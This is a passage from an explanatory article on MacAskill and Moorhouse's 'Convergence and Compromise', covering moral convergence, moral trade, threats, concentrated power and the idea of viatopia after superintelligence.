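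When MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised the essay in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a commenter pointed out that they had no particular reason to use two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary, but the walkers would also drift apart in ten dimensions. A more serious limitation is that nothing pulls independent random walks together. If some arguments are better than others, reflection might bring people's views closer together, so the model illustrates divergence without giving much reason to expect it.

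### Why past progress is weak evidence

Optimists can also point to the decline of slavery and the spread of democracy and women's rights. If people became wiser with more education, moral progress might continue until they reached the truth. But we are judging the past by values that the same history gave us. *Convergence and Compromise* illustrates this with a passage by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which a man watching a sunset feels lucky that the line of light on the water points straight at him, while his friends further along the beach each see a line pointing at them.

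The trend may also have causes unrelated to moral truth. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. Liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Trade and the fear of war may have encouraged countries to conform. The trend is also uncertain, since Jackson and Medvedev found national values moving apart.

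Progress by one standard can be decline by another. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had gone on having at least four children on average. A total utilitarian might count the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

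Oppressed groups often won their rights by protesting, striking and persuading others. Even real moral progress may therefore have relied on people's ability to advocate for themselves, which won't help with the questions that remain. Chickens can't protest or persuade us, and neither can people who will never exist unless we create them. Engineers might also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

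The commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary was more hopeful, because people may have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics as they become richer and happier. The commenter thought that most people don't look for moral truths, but that the few who do could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that ethics still competes with other leisure activities among the very rich, and that bad ideas may spread better than good ones. The commenter answered that if how easily ideas spread were unrelated to whether they were true, a small push towards the truth would still have an effect. But that effect might not be enough for most people to accept the truth before they made irreversible choices.

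### If moral realism is true, and if it is false

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, because there would then be a truth for everyone to discover. But they expect the correct view to seem strange, even alien, to most people. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might choose not to learn a truth that would oblige them to give up what they want, just as they might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Others think a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, in which case everyone might learn the truth and act as they did before.

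This argument depends heavily on the correct view being strange, which realism itself doesn't imply. If the correct view resembled common sense, people would have less reason to avoid learning it or to ignore it afterwards.

If moral realism is false, there is less of a gap between what is good and what people want, but people have less reason to agree. On a simple form of anti-realism, one future is better than another for a person if she prefers it. On a more sophisticated form, it is better if she would prefer it after an idealised process of reflection. But she would have to choose that process, including how much weight to give her intuitions and how much to give simpler theories, and how far she was willing to move from her present views. Other people could choose differently without making a mistake.

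Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that two people might want very different futures even if both became classical utilitarians. The two people would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. People may share many preferences, but these were never precise enough to pick one experience from a vast range that nobody has had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare agreeing on one to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

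Some early readers replied that, after reflection, they would also want other people to get what those people want. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be her best friend forever. The readers and the other people may all have changed beyond recognition by the time they finish reflecting.

The essay sets a high standard for agreement, and a definition of existential catastrophe may need less. Suppose each of the two utilitarians thinks the other's ideal future is 10% as valuable as her own. If they judge outcomes against the best attainable future, each will class the other's utopia as a catastrophe. Greaves's test compares outcomes with what one currently expects, so neither will class the other's utopia as a catastrophe if she currently expects nothing better. Both may also agree that a miserable dictatorship would be a catastrophe.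 Reflection could therefore lead people to agree on many catastrophes even if they don't agree on a goal.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that humans would converge after reflection on a goal that aliens or AI systems wouldn't share, though many people expect this. If good arguments or the nature of experience draw minds towards the truth, they should also draw some minds that aren't human. If nothing draws minds towards the truth, shared human preferences are probably too imprecise to produce agreement on their own. They therefore think either broad convergence or almost none is more likely than convergence among humans alone.

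### What superintelligent advice would change

A superintelligent AI, far more capable than the best human thinkers, might make reflection much easier. It could correct factual errors and point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years, from different starting points. If most moral disagreement comes from ignorance or poor reasoning, much of it might disappear.

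The advice would have less effect on disagreements that have other causes. People with different starting points and different ideas of how to reflect might reach different conclusions without making any factual or logical mistakes. People might also restrict the questions they ask. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and a religious community might likewise ask an AI how to serve its faith but not whether the faith is true.

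Others might hear the conclusion and ignore it. You might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would no longer give your partner's interests any special weight, and still buy your partner a birthday present. The reasons for a conclusion can also be hard to explain to someone who hasn't done the same reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to persuading a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

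An optimist could add that AI advisers might teach people to treat their own intuitions as weak evidence and defer to everyone's considered opinion. People's actions might then converge even if their intuitions didn't, but they would first have to agree on whose opinions to count.

Advanced technology might also make people so rich that they had nothing left to want for themselves and spent the rest on doing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but they doubt that altruism would dominate, since some people might still want more for themselves, such as a collection of galaxies. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This probably understates billionaires' generosity, since Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in a footnote that gifts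 may account for 20–50% of what billionaires spend. A generous person might also give everything to a mistaken cause.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a partial convergence, where a minority finds the correct view, wants to act on it, and bargains with everyone else. By a minority they mean at least about one person in a million, or some 8,000 people today. This minority could use moral trade (the subject of a 2015 paper by Ord), exchanging favours with others for moral reasons. For example, someone who cares most about litter can agree to recycle if someone who cares most about recycling stops dropping litter. Both then think the world has improved, though they still disagree about what matters most.

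Trade could achieve much more on a cosmic scale. Suppose nine people in ten hold a bounded view that a flourishing Milky Way would be almost as good as any possible future, while the tenth holds the total view. If they divide the 20 billion reachable galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the total utilitarians can achieve only about 10% of the value they think possible. The total utilitarians could instead offer the majority more resources now, to help people already alive, in return for every galaxy except the Milky Way. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

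Trade works less well if each group thinks twice as many resources would be twice as good. Each group then wants every galaxy it could get, so one group's gain is usually the other's loss. They might still find a compromise that serves both, such as a society of people who are blissful and wise. But similar views can be especially hard to combine. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

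The share of resources that people with the correct view control before any trade therefore matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a hundred is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in ten of those who want resources almost without limit. Superintelligent advisers could help the groups find good bargains, and reliably enforced contracts could let people trade without trusting one another.

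### Threats and concentrated power

The ability to make binding commitments could also make threats more effective. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice to either outcome.

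*Convergence and Compromise* gives an example of how much harm threats could do. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, in the worst way possible. If good and bad have equal weight, the value of the future falls only from 100 to 98. If bad outcomes weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, the remaining 99% of resources produce 99 units of good and the threats produce 100 units of bad, so the future is worse than nothing.

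A reader of the newsletter version of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* wondered whether threats would still be a problem if moral realism were true, since more intelligent people should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. Better judgment would help if people made threats because they were too sure of a mistaken morality. But it wouldn't stop Alice, who might know that cruelty to animals is wrong and not care. Laws might stop her, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values could agree on a stable system that reliably prevented such threats.

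Concentrated power could also prevent trade. Suppose 1% of people hold the correct view. If everyone has equal power, that group controls 1% of it for certain. If a randomly chosen person rules the world, the group has a 1% chance of controlling everything. The group's average share is 1% either way, but a single ruler has nobody to trade with. If trade would turn a 1% share into half of the attainable value, and a ruler who lacked the correct view would produce nothing of value, the expected value is 50% with equal power but only 1% with a single ruler. The commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary explained the argument similarly and added that people who seek power have worse values on average.

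A majority could do similar damage by banning something that only a minority values. The essay compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, drugs that most voters don't want but some people value highly. Trade also doesn't help if the future results from competition that nobody controls, or if an early decision has already made the best futures impossible.

### How good a surviving future might be

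In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of its future was less than 1% of what it could be. After first hearing some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised this to nearly 10%. He lowered it to 5–10% after studying them in more depth.

The figures are one philosopher's judgement, not the result of a calculation. They also exclude s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill calls this "a big caveat" in the newsletter. Someone who takes the argument about threats seriously might therefore reach a much lower or even negative figure.

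A future with a low percentage isn't necessarily bleak, since even the common-sense utopia scores close to zero on some views. In the 2026 *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said the joy and freedom in such a world would still be real. He also allowed that some more optimistic positions aren't "totally doomed". For example, a person might want only a pleasant neighbourhood and no atrocities elsewhere, and expect to get both through trade.

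In the same thread, Moorhouse contrasted people who think a great future must remain recognisably human in its values with people who think it must be radically different. Their disagreement about successors also affects the long reflection, since artificial successors might reach different conclusions from humans, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether the successors could take part.

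### Viatopia

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) generalises the idea of the long reflection. A viatopia is an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that future may be. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. In a podcast interview the following month, summarised by Wiblin, he argued that trying to make today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors we can't yet see.

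The newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. MacAskill estimates that present society, even if it survives, reaches only 5–10% of that value. He adds that the reflection might not take long with superintelligent help, so a viatopia need not last long.

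The definition still refers to the best outcome, so the circularity objection applies to it too. MacAskill answers with a provisional list of things that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help it choose well, including keeping its options open and letting good arguments influence its decisions. Most people could probably agree that low catastrophic risk is useful. Abundance and advanced technology are more disputed, since the anarcho-primitivist doesn't consider them useful.

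Reflection could also come too late. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, warns that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century. It presents influencing them as a way to improve the future other than reducing existential risk. A commenter on its forum version replied that most changes of this kind would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible, and so would be existential catastrophes. The total view may support this reply in many cases, but on a bounded view some of the same changes might reduce the future's value only slightly.

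Other critics doubt that people can carry out the plan. One reader of the newsletter version called the hope of a useful consensus "an intellectual utopianism in itself", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have the necessary discussion. Another commenter, Charbel Raphael, said that shared values usually emerge from history rather than design, but he thought agreement on a few principles was possible and gave the UN Charter as a precedent. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why we should aim at a target we will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society we have. The two approaches may often lead to the same policies, since preventing a dictatorship serves both.

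Another reader of the newsletter version suggested that humanity should never adopt a final goal and instead keep its options open forever. That would avoid a permanent mistake but would also rule out any future that requires a permanent commitment, such as a promise never to disturb other galaxies. MacAskill's conditions for a viatopia conflict in a similar way, because he wants both a wide range of possible futures and institutions that people can't easily overturn. For example, a constitution that protected open debate for a million years would have to stay in force even if later generations debated it and wanted something else.
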